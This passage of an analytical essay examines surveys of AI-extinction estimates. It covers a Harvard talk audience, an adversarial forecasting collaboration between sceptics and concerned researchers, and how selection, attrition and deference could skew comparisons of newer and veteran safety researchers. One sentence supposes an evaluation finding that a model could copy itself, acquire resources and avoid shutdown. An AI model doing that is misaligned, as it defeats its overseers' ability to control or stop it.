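People with little familiarity also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs. That may be right, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour could produce the same pattern in people who understood little of the argument.

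The familiarity measure is also a problem, because attendees rated their familiarity only in the second survey, after the event. Someone who had just heard a lot of surprising things might decide they had known only "a little" before, while someone who had heard nothing new would be more likely to say "a great deal". That would link low familiarity to large changes in estimates even if actual prior knowledge made no difference.

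### How much to trust the result

Soares gave the talk, wrote the book with Yudkowsky and is one of the study's two authors. Kestin, the other, moderated the conversation. Both had a stake in the event making a difference, which is a reason for some caution. But the counts are simple, and they report the experts' decline and list most of the study's weaknesses.

The statistics need more care than the counts. Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times as likely if changes tend to go upwards as they are if up and down are equally likely. The figure comes from the 35 people who changed their answers:

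(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

This ratio measures how lopsided the changes were, not how large they were. It is also the largest ratio possible for these data, because the calculation uses the upward tendency that best fits the results. There is little doubt that estimates went up, but the average rise was only about six points.

Some of those six points may have nothing to do with the argument. Attendees who had just spent an hour with Soares may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them, though the polling was anonymous. The 40 people who filled in only the first survey are missing, and some may have left early because the talk failed to interest them. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been

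89 × 6.4 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points

No comparison group answered the questions twice without hearing Soares. Field's experiment had a rough equivalent, a neutral article, which had about the same slight effect on concern as the alarming texts. Those changes may have been due to chance, but they are a reason not to attribute all of a small rise to the content of a talk.

Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's mean estimate was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' version of the question in 2023. That gap of 34 points is more than five times the average change during the event. The different wording, the answer ranges and more than two years of AI progress must explain part of it. Much of the rest probably comes from who chose to attend. Beforehand, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority,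 whereas about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The second study tried hard to change the minds of people with firm views. It grew out of the 2022 tournament in which AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI far higher than skilled forecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers thought the discussion was too superficial to be a fair test. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction.

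The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together under a neutral moderator to find out why they disagree.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting mostly short-term world events, and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. To find them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely. It expected all of the concerned participants to give more than 10%, but three started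 at 10% or lower, including one at 4%, just above the most worried sceptic's 3%.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for events that would change their minds. Participants also argued on a private forum, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

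They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years. The definition excludes a future in which AI systems hold all the power but billions of people live on. The estimates should therefore be lower than answers to the Harvard question, which had no deadline and included disempowerment.

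| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

(The lowest starting figure was a typing error; that participant meant 0.0001%.)

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, but by only about 8% in log-odds.

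### Why people moved

Participants usually gave a reason when they changed a forecast, and the reasons are more useful than the averages.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited regulation or the response to AI outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, more than half of the 55 points the six lost in total. A fourth went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive for a time, which the definition excluded. A fifth found the record of *Homo sapiens* in wiping out other human species less bleak than they had thought. The sixth gave no reason.

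The sceptics' arguments therefore seem to have caused little of the decline in the concerned group's estimates. Three of the six might well have lowered their estimates just from following the news. The same changes could not have appeared in Kestin and Soares's survey, because someone who has assumed that nobody will impede the companies has no reason to revise their answer when regulators start paying attention. One participant halved their estimate because of public reaction, which gives some idea of how much that assumption can matter to one person.

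Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the group did not move in a consistent direction. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after worrying about a dangerous period when AI systems have growing power over humans but are not yet clearly superior. Another realised on a call that they saw a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. If you expect to revise a forecast upwards, it is already too low, so this participant raised it.

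Three sceptics were influenced by what other people believed. One doubled a very low forecast because most participants' forecasts were higher, commenting "Wisdom of the crowds." Another was influenced partly by how worried Geoffrey Hinton and other developers of the technology were. The third raised their forecast after a discussion of instrumental convergence and after hearing that a particular person, whose name the institute removed, saw more risk than expected, but lowered it again after thinking about regulation. All three clearly deferred to worried people, but the changes were tiny in absolute terms, with the first sceptic's forecast ending at 0.02%.

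Rosenberg and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked what future events would change participants' minds. For the sceptics, one of the most informative events was other superforecasters becoming more or less worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was alignment researchers changing their minds, which would not have moved the median sceptic at all. The researchers think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence rather than something to copy, but they could not separate the two explanations. This suggests that it matters whom people entering AI safety come to see as peers.

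### Why the sceptics stayed put

Little of the remaining disagreement comes from the camps misunderstanding each other. By the end of the project, each camp could list the other's best arguments roughly as its members would have, but the median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is very hard, and they distrusted untested chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Both groups gave a median probability of about 90% that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. When the institute asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the medians were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the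 sceptics, so much of the dispute was about when things would go wrong.

The sceptics said they would raise their estimates if an organisation that tests AI models found by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 0.25%, and two would go to 5%. However, participants were unreliable judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but a few later lowered them substantially because of policymakers' attention to AI.

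Such stubbornness is common when experts argue with each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about a third of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. Roughly a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated.

### Familiarity and prior leaning

An hour with Soares raised the Harvard audience's mean estimate by six points, while 80 hours of work in the forecasting experiment raised the median sceptic's estimate by 0.02 points. Taken at face value, these results mean that a strong argument persuades people who already lean towards its conclusion and has almost no effect on those who don't.

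Part of this contrast comes from the scale. A person at 50% can easily move by six points, but the same rise would make a 0.1% estimate 61 times as high. On the log-odds scale, the Harvard audience's mean rose by 0.26 and the sceptics' median by 0.18, so the shifts were not very different. The groups differed more clearly in direction, since five times as many Harvard attendees raised their estimates as lowered them, while the sceptics split almost evenly.

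The effects of initial leaning and familiarity are also hard to separate. At Harvard, people's familiarity with the subject significantly predicted whose estimates changed, but their estimates before the event did not. The sceptics in the institute's project had low estimates, but they had also spent months on the question in a 2022 tournament. The institute picked people who were still below 1%, so anyone the tournament had persuaded would probably not have qualified. Both studies therefore fit a simpler explanation, that the case for AI catastrophe changes people's estimates mainly when it is new to them. Nobody has yet tested eight weeks of exposure on sceptics who know nothing about the subject.

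If estimates change mainly because the arguments are new to people, surveying them when they enter the field may be too late to see the effect. Many people who apply for a safety fellowship have read about AI risk for years and would describe their familiarity as "a great deal". At Harvard, people who chose that answer changed their estimates by only three points on average.

A first year in the field could still change people's estimates a lot, because it differs from both studies in ways that might matter more than the arguments. A new researcher has a mentor, a salary and colleagues whose good opinion counts, all for longer than eight weeks. Kestin and Soares measured opinion within minutes of the event's end and report no later follow-up, so even the 12-point rise among the least familiar attendees may have faded by the following week. Any study of newcomers would benefit from asking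 people to explain each change, as the institute did. Without those explanations, the sceptic who deferred to the crowd would have looked the same as one who had found a better argument.

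## What sampling and selection do to the comparison

Any comparison of newer and established researchers has to draw on surveys that reached different people in different years. The table lists the main surveys. Its figures for AI Impacts' 2024 edition come from Portfolio, and a dash means that a probability was either not requested or not published.

| Survey | Population | Replies (response rate, if known) | Outcome | Median | Details recorded |
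|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | 75 of 135 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | Employer |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | Researchers on long-term AI topics | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Future worth drastically less because AI does not do what its deployers wanted | 30% | Employer, type of work |
| Conjecture, April 2023 | Its own staff | 23 (probably most) | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 70% | None published |
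| Rosenberg and colleagues, April–May 2023 | 11 concerned participants, 11 sceptics | 22, hand-picked | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% and 0.1% at the start | Camp |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | AI researchers | 2,778 (15%) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | Career length, university or industry |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | Self-described LessWrongers | 558 | Death of more than 90% of people by 2100, any cause | 35% | Years in the community, occupation, how they found the site |
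| AE Studio, early 2024 | Alignment researchers | About 125 | Views on timelines, progress and a pause | – | Years in alignment, employer |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | Authors of AI papers | 4,260 (4%) | Greatest worry about AI | – | Type of employer |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | 1,580 analysed (10%) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 10% | Probably as in 2023 |
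| Field, 2025 | Mostly AI researchers | 111 of 1,090 (10%) | Agreement with nine statements | – | University, industry or safety |
| MATS, third quarter of 2025 | Former fellows | 123 | Careers | – | Cohort, employer |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Invited leaders | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | None published |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | Audience of a public talk | 89 of about 180 (49%) | Extinction or disempowerment if AI companies proceed unimpeded | 50% before the talk | Occupation, familiarity with the arguments |

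None of these surveys of people who work on AI safety gives both a probability of catastrophe and the respondents' time in the field. Bensinger, Clarke's team, Sala at Conjecture and the summit organisers published probabilities without years of experience. AE Studio and MATS know how long their respondents had been in the field but published no probabilities. AI Impacts has both, but it surveyed AI researchers in general, so its experience data don't measure time in safety work. Even fewer surveys record how respondents entered the field. The LessWrong census comes closest, because it asked people how they had found the site.

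Nobody can say how much of the 45-point gap between Conjecture's 70% and the summit leaders' 25% is due to seniority. Most of Conjecture's staff had arrived within the previous two years, but the two groups also differ in employer, year, question, deadline and how they came to be in the sample.

### Four ways to get a gap without influence

Even if nobody in AI safety ever changed anyone else's mind, newer and established researchers could give different estimates because of who enters the field, who leaves it, who answers surveys and when people joined.

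People who already worry about AI are more likely to choose a job making it safe. In AI Impacts' 2024 data, 26% of researchers gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If those researchers were three times as likely as their colleagues to move into safety work, they would make up

(3 × 0.26) / (3 × 0.26 + 0.74) ≈ 51%

of the people who moved. The median mover would then give about 25%, the same as the median summit attendee, without anyone having become more worried. The match is partly luck, since the summit question covered other causes and many safety researchers never published in machine learning. Still, a fairly weak filter at the door would be enough to produce the gap between safety leaders and the wider field.

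Estimates from newcomers and veterans can also differ if selection into the field has changed. Someone who joined in 2012 had few employers to choose from and was making an unusual career choice, so probably only very worried people joined. A paid fellowship in 2025 may attract people with milder concerns. Veterans have also been through more rounds of selection than newcomers. A fellow who wants a permanent job has to be hired by another set of people, who may prefer applicants who share their view of the danger.

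Some views make people more likely to leave. A researcher who decides the risk is 2% may go back to ordinary machine learning, which raises the average among those who stay. One who decides it is 95% may give up on research as pointless, which lowers the average. SMARTmania reports that in Palisade's interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, Neel Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish said he had left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight. People who leave a company for reasons like Ladish's may well stay in the field, so they could lower the company's average without affecting the field's. None of the surveys in the table followed up people who had left AI safety altogether, and it is unclear whether people with low estimates or people with high ones leave more often.

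Worried people may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI risk. AI Impacts has worked hardest to prevent this bias. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. It also separately analyzed respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and therefore had no strong reason to take part. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

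These precautions would be hard to copy in a survey of safety researchers, who tend to know the people who write to them and would guess the topic. There is also no subgroup among them that has barely thought about the subject. The organisers can mainly try to get more people to answer. Clarke and colleagues missed 60 of the 135 people they invited. Even if all 60 would have answered lower than every respondent, or all 60 higher, the median for the full group would lie between the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest answers received. Bensinger missed about 73 of 117, more than half, so the true median for that group could in principle be any number.

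Both response rates are respectable. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%. Less formal sources have bigger problems. The people who agreed to Palisade's interviews mostly had views they wanted to share, and Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them. Newcomers may also learn the field's opinions from lists of famous people's estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts a mean of 14.4% from a survey of AI researchers next to individual estimates, such as computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Such lists include people who have publicly given a number, and extreme numbers are more likely to be repeated.

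Finally, people who joined in different years joined different fields. Imagine that everyone keeps their first-day estimate for life, that the people who joined in 2014 averaged 40%, and that those who joined in 2024 averaged 20%. A survey in 2026 would show veterans 20 points above newcomers, as if ten more years of experience had made them more worried. The organisers could not tell the difference from that survey alone, because

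years in the field = year of the survey − year of entry

and in any one survey everybody with two years' experience entered in the same year. Repeating the survey helps, but the date of the survey can have an effect of its own, as when a new AI system alarms everybody at once. Any two of the three quantities determine the remaining one, so a steady trend in the answers can always be explained in more than one way. Social scientists call this the age–period–cohort problem. It becomes easier with a comparison group outside the field. If AI researchers' estimates rose by the same amount in the same months, the news is a more likely cause than anything that happens to people inside AI safety.

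### A worked example

Take 100 people who enter the field at the same time. Sixty of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and forty put it at 50%, so their mean is

(60 × 10 + 40 × 50) / 100 = 26%

Five years later nobody has changed their mind, but half of the less worried people have left. The mean of the 70 who remain is

(30 × 10 + 40 × 50) / 70 ≈ 33%

The mean can also rise to about 33% if nobody leaves but the more worried people are twice as likely to answer a survey. If 30% of the less worried and 60% of the more worried reply, the survey gets 18 answers of 10% and 24 answers of 50%.

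| What happens to the 100 entrants | Answers of 10% | Answers of 50% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays and answers | 60 | 40 | 26% | 10% |
| Half of the less worried leave | 30 | 40 | 33% | 50% |
| The more worried answer twice as often | 18 | 24 | 33% | 50% |
| Half of the more worried leave | 60 | 20 | 20% | 10% |

The median does even worse than the mean here, jumping from 10% to 50% because the more worried people go from a minority of the answers to a majority. The median is not robust when a group splits into two camps and one of them shrinks.

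A twofold difference in response rates is plausible. If five or six of the people who named no employer in Bensinger's survey were from MIRI, which is consistent with his averages, then about 60% of the MIRI staff he contacted replied, compared with about a third of everyone else.

Selection can also hide influence. Suppose that half of the more worried people leave and that colleagues persuade each of the 60 less worried people to go from 10% to 18%. The mean among those who stay is

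(60 × 18 + 20 × 50) / 80 = 26%

which is exactly where it started. Three-quarters of the remaining researchers have nearly doubled their estimates, and a survey that compared averages would show no change. So if newcomers and veterans gave identical answers, that would not rule out influence either.

### How many people a comparison needs

Safety researchers disagree so much that small groups can differ a lot by chance. The answers at the 2026 summit had a standard deviation of 24.2 points. If each of two groups has *n* members and a similar spread, the standard error of the difference between their means is

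24.2 × √(2/*n*)

With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 7.7 points. By the usual convention, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the observed gap would have to be at least about 15 points. If the true gap were 15 points, the observed one would fall short of that threshold about half of the time. A survey of this size would detect a true gap four times in five only if that gap were at least about 21 points.

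A smaller gap needs many more people. To detect a true gap of five points four times in five, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24.2² / 5² ≈ 370

people, or about 740 altogether. Clarke and colleagues, Bensinger and the summit organisers received 178 usable replies between them, and some people may have answered more than one of the surveys. The seven-point gap in the worked example would need about 190 people in each group. If Yudkowsky's near-certainty spreads to a minority, organisers may care more about the share of people with very high estimates than about the mean. At the summit, 15% of respondents gave 70% or more. Showing that the share was twice as high among newcomers would take about 120 people in each group.

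Including entry route makes the comparison harder. Three routes and two levels of seniority make six groups, and 370 people in each would total more than 2,200.

Surveys can be more precise than these figures suggest, because the formula treats respondents as a random draw from a much larger population. AI safety is small enough that an organiser could try to ask everyone in some parts of it. If 100 of the 117 people Bensinger contacted had replied, with the same spread of answers as at the summit, the standard error of their mean as an estimate for all 117 would have been about 0.9 points, compared with about 2.4 points for 100 people drawn at random from thousands.

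Asking the same people twice also helps, because each person's second answer can be compared with their first. A single MATS cohort would therefore usually be enough to detect an average change of five points.

### Deference or agreement

If a large, careful survey found that newcomers' estimates rose towards Yudkowsky's after they joined, by more than selection could explain, the newcomers might have either deferred to him or been convinced by his arguments.

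In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Garfinkel argued that people estimating AI risk should give Yudkowsky no more weight than anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He accepted that Yudkowsky's arguments deserve attention and that AI may be the most serious existential risk, though his own estimate of the risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him.

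Garfinkel's case rests on Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. At about twenty, Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small group with little computing power producing an AI that would soon transform the world economy, whereas progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked. He later conceded that his post had not done enough to support its main claim, because it never weighed this record against the fact that Yudkowsky had thought about the subject longer than almost anyone. Garfinkel still believed the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

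His best evidence that deference affects people's views was the reaction to "Death with Dignity". He wrote that the essay contained no significant new arguments and that a similar one by somebody else would have had nothing like the same effect, so people must have been responding to what Yudkowsky believed. That seems right, but a strong reaction can include anger and disagreement, and nobody measured whether readers' estimates went up.

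Yudkowsky published a second essay a couple of months later that set out the arguments missing from the first. Asking the same people for their estimates before the first essay, between the two, and after the second would have come close to separating deference from persuasion, since a rise after the first could owe little to new reasoning. Bensinger's survey took place eleven months before the first essay, too early to make this comparison.

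Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed in his reply that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he thought Garfinkel's claims were much too strong. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that few people had been better than Yudkowsky at finding important ones. He recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight. He also said the effective altruism community had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and he found this more compelling than anything in Garfinkel's post. Garfinkel answered that being an innovative thinker is different from having reliable probabilities.

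Ngo's point about the community depends on why its members changed their minds. If thousands of people did so after examining the arguments and evidence, their agreement is a good reason to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. If they did so because they trusted him, counting their agreement means counting his opinion twice. Ngo and Yudkowsky were therefore arguing partly about a fact that a survey could have established, but neither had the data.

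Rohin Shah disagreed with Ngo about how much the exact number matters. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%. For someone who believes that, preventing an engineered pandemic from ending civilisation matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI destroys the rest. For someone below 50%, as Shah was, the same work still matters in more than half of possible futures, so AI risk reduces its value by less than half. A newcomer who adopts a specific estimate could therefore choose a different career from one who adopts only the general concern.

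Asking respondents for both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view would help to tell the cases apart. Two fellows might each put the risk at 35% all things considered, but one might put it at 15% based on the arguments alone, while the other would still say 35%. An ordinary questionnaire would record 35% for both.

Someone who defers a good deal can also have an all-things-considered estimate that matches their independent impression. Ngo's independent impression was 15 to 20% for Yudkowsky's general view of the problem. He thought his all-things-considered figure was about the same, because deferring to Yudkowsky and deferring to everyone who thinks Yudkowsky is completely wrong cancelled out. A survey should therefore also ask respondents which people's opinions they took into account.

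In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named up to three people they deferred to on when advanced AI would arrive. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) report in *Deference on AI timelines* that the most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Yudkowsky was in a middle group with Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. The survey was open to anyone and was not about catastrophe, but it suggests that people on these forums had several authorities to choose from. One reader suspected that some of the less often named people were themselves deferring to the most often named ones. If so, the answers understate how much deference there was.

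Some respondents may have claimed an independent view because it sounds better, and others may not know whether they have one. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, advised people who ask for a forecast to also ask how the person reached it, and suspected that this would improve discussions of p(doom) too. A commenter replied that what people take for technical evidence is nearly always someone's testimony. A listener who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may believe it because they trust the speaker, and use the reasons as an excuse. Clarke admitted to doing this a lot.

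Experienced people also find it difficult to separate their own views from deference to others. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a forum post about forecasts of advanced AI, usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, to avoid setting off a cascade of deference, but finds it hard to remove deference completely from views formed by talking to many people. Newcomers have the further problem that someone else has chosen what they read. A fellow who reads ten good arguments for catastrophe and two against it may reason honestly and still reach a high estimate partly because of that selection.

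The difference between the two numbers is therefore better treated as a lower limit on deference. Organisers could also ask people to explain the main argument behind their estimate and the best objection to it, then have readers who cannot see the estimates judge the explanations. If fellows with high estimates explained the case for catastrophe no better than fellows with low ones, deference would be a more plausible source of the difference.

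### A survey that could answer the question

A useful survey would start with a complete list of the people it is about. The organisers would fix a date, list everyone then working on AI safety using staff pages, fellowship cohorts, grant records and recent safety papers, and publish the rules for inclusion. They could then calculate an accurate response rate and compare respondents with non-respondents on facts they can look up, such as employer and type of work, as AI Impacts did for AI researchers in 2023. The list would include people from MIRI, AI companies, universities and campaign groups, so nobody could complain that the choice of invitees had determined the result. An organisation with no known position on AI risk should send the invitations, because several of Bensinger's respondents knew what he thought.

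The wording should stay the same every year. AI Impacts' question about loss of control would again be a good choice, and a second question could add a deadline, such as 2100. Respondents should write in a number, since a list of options may push them towards one end. The organisers could give a random tenth of respondents a different version to find out how much the wording matters. They could also ask some people the same question again after three weeks, when few will have learned anything new. The differences between their two answers would show how much of the variation is noise.

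Each respondent would give the years they first read seriously about AI risk and first did paid or full-time work on it. For someone who found LessWrong at school, these could be ten years apart. Respondents would tick every route into the field that applied, including machine learning research, rationalist or effective altruist groups, a course, a fellowship and policy work, and mark the most important one. They would give two estimates, one reflecting their independent impression and the other their all-things-considered view, and name up to three people whose opinions affected the second.

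The organisers would then ask the same people the same questions every year, and each new group of entrants in their first month. Ideally they would also survey narrowly rejected fellowship applicants and a sample of AI researchers, to show how the news affected everyone's estimates. Following individuals removes the difficulty in the worked example, because a person's answers change only if they change their mind, no matter who else leaves or joins.

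That only works if the organisers can still reach the people who leave. They should ask for a personal email address at the start, since a work address stops working when the job ends, and offer leavers a larger payment to answer a questionnaire of three or four questions. In the worked example, 30 people with low estimates left. Including their answers would bring the mean back down from 33% to 26% and show that the field had not made anyone more worried. The questionnaire should also ask why they left, so that the organisers can distinguish people who stopped believing in the danger from people who could not find a job.

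To ask the same people again, the organisers must link each person's answers over time, which makes confidentiality harder to protect. In a field this small, someone's employer, entry year and route into the field may be enough to identify them. An outside institution could hold the list linking names to answers, and the published tables could combine small groups. The consent form should also let other researchers apply for access to the data, to avoid the restriction the 2020 team came to regret.

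The first round would provide the missing comparison between newcomers and veterans, with all the selection problems described above. Evidence about influence would take another year or two, and it would apply only to people who joined from then on. The organisers could ask someone who entered in 2012 what they believed on their first day, but the answer would depend on a memory more than a decade old.
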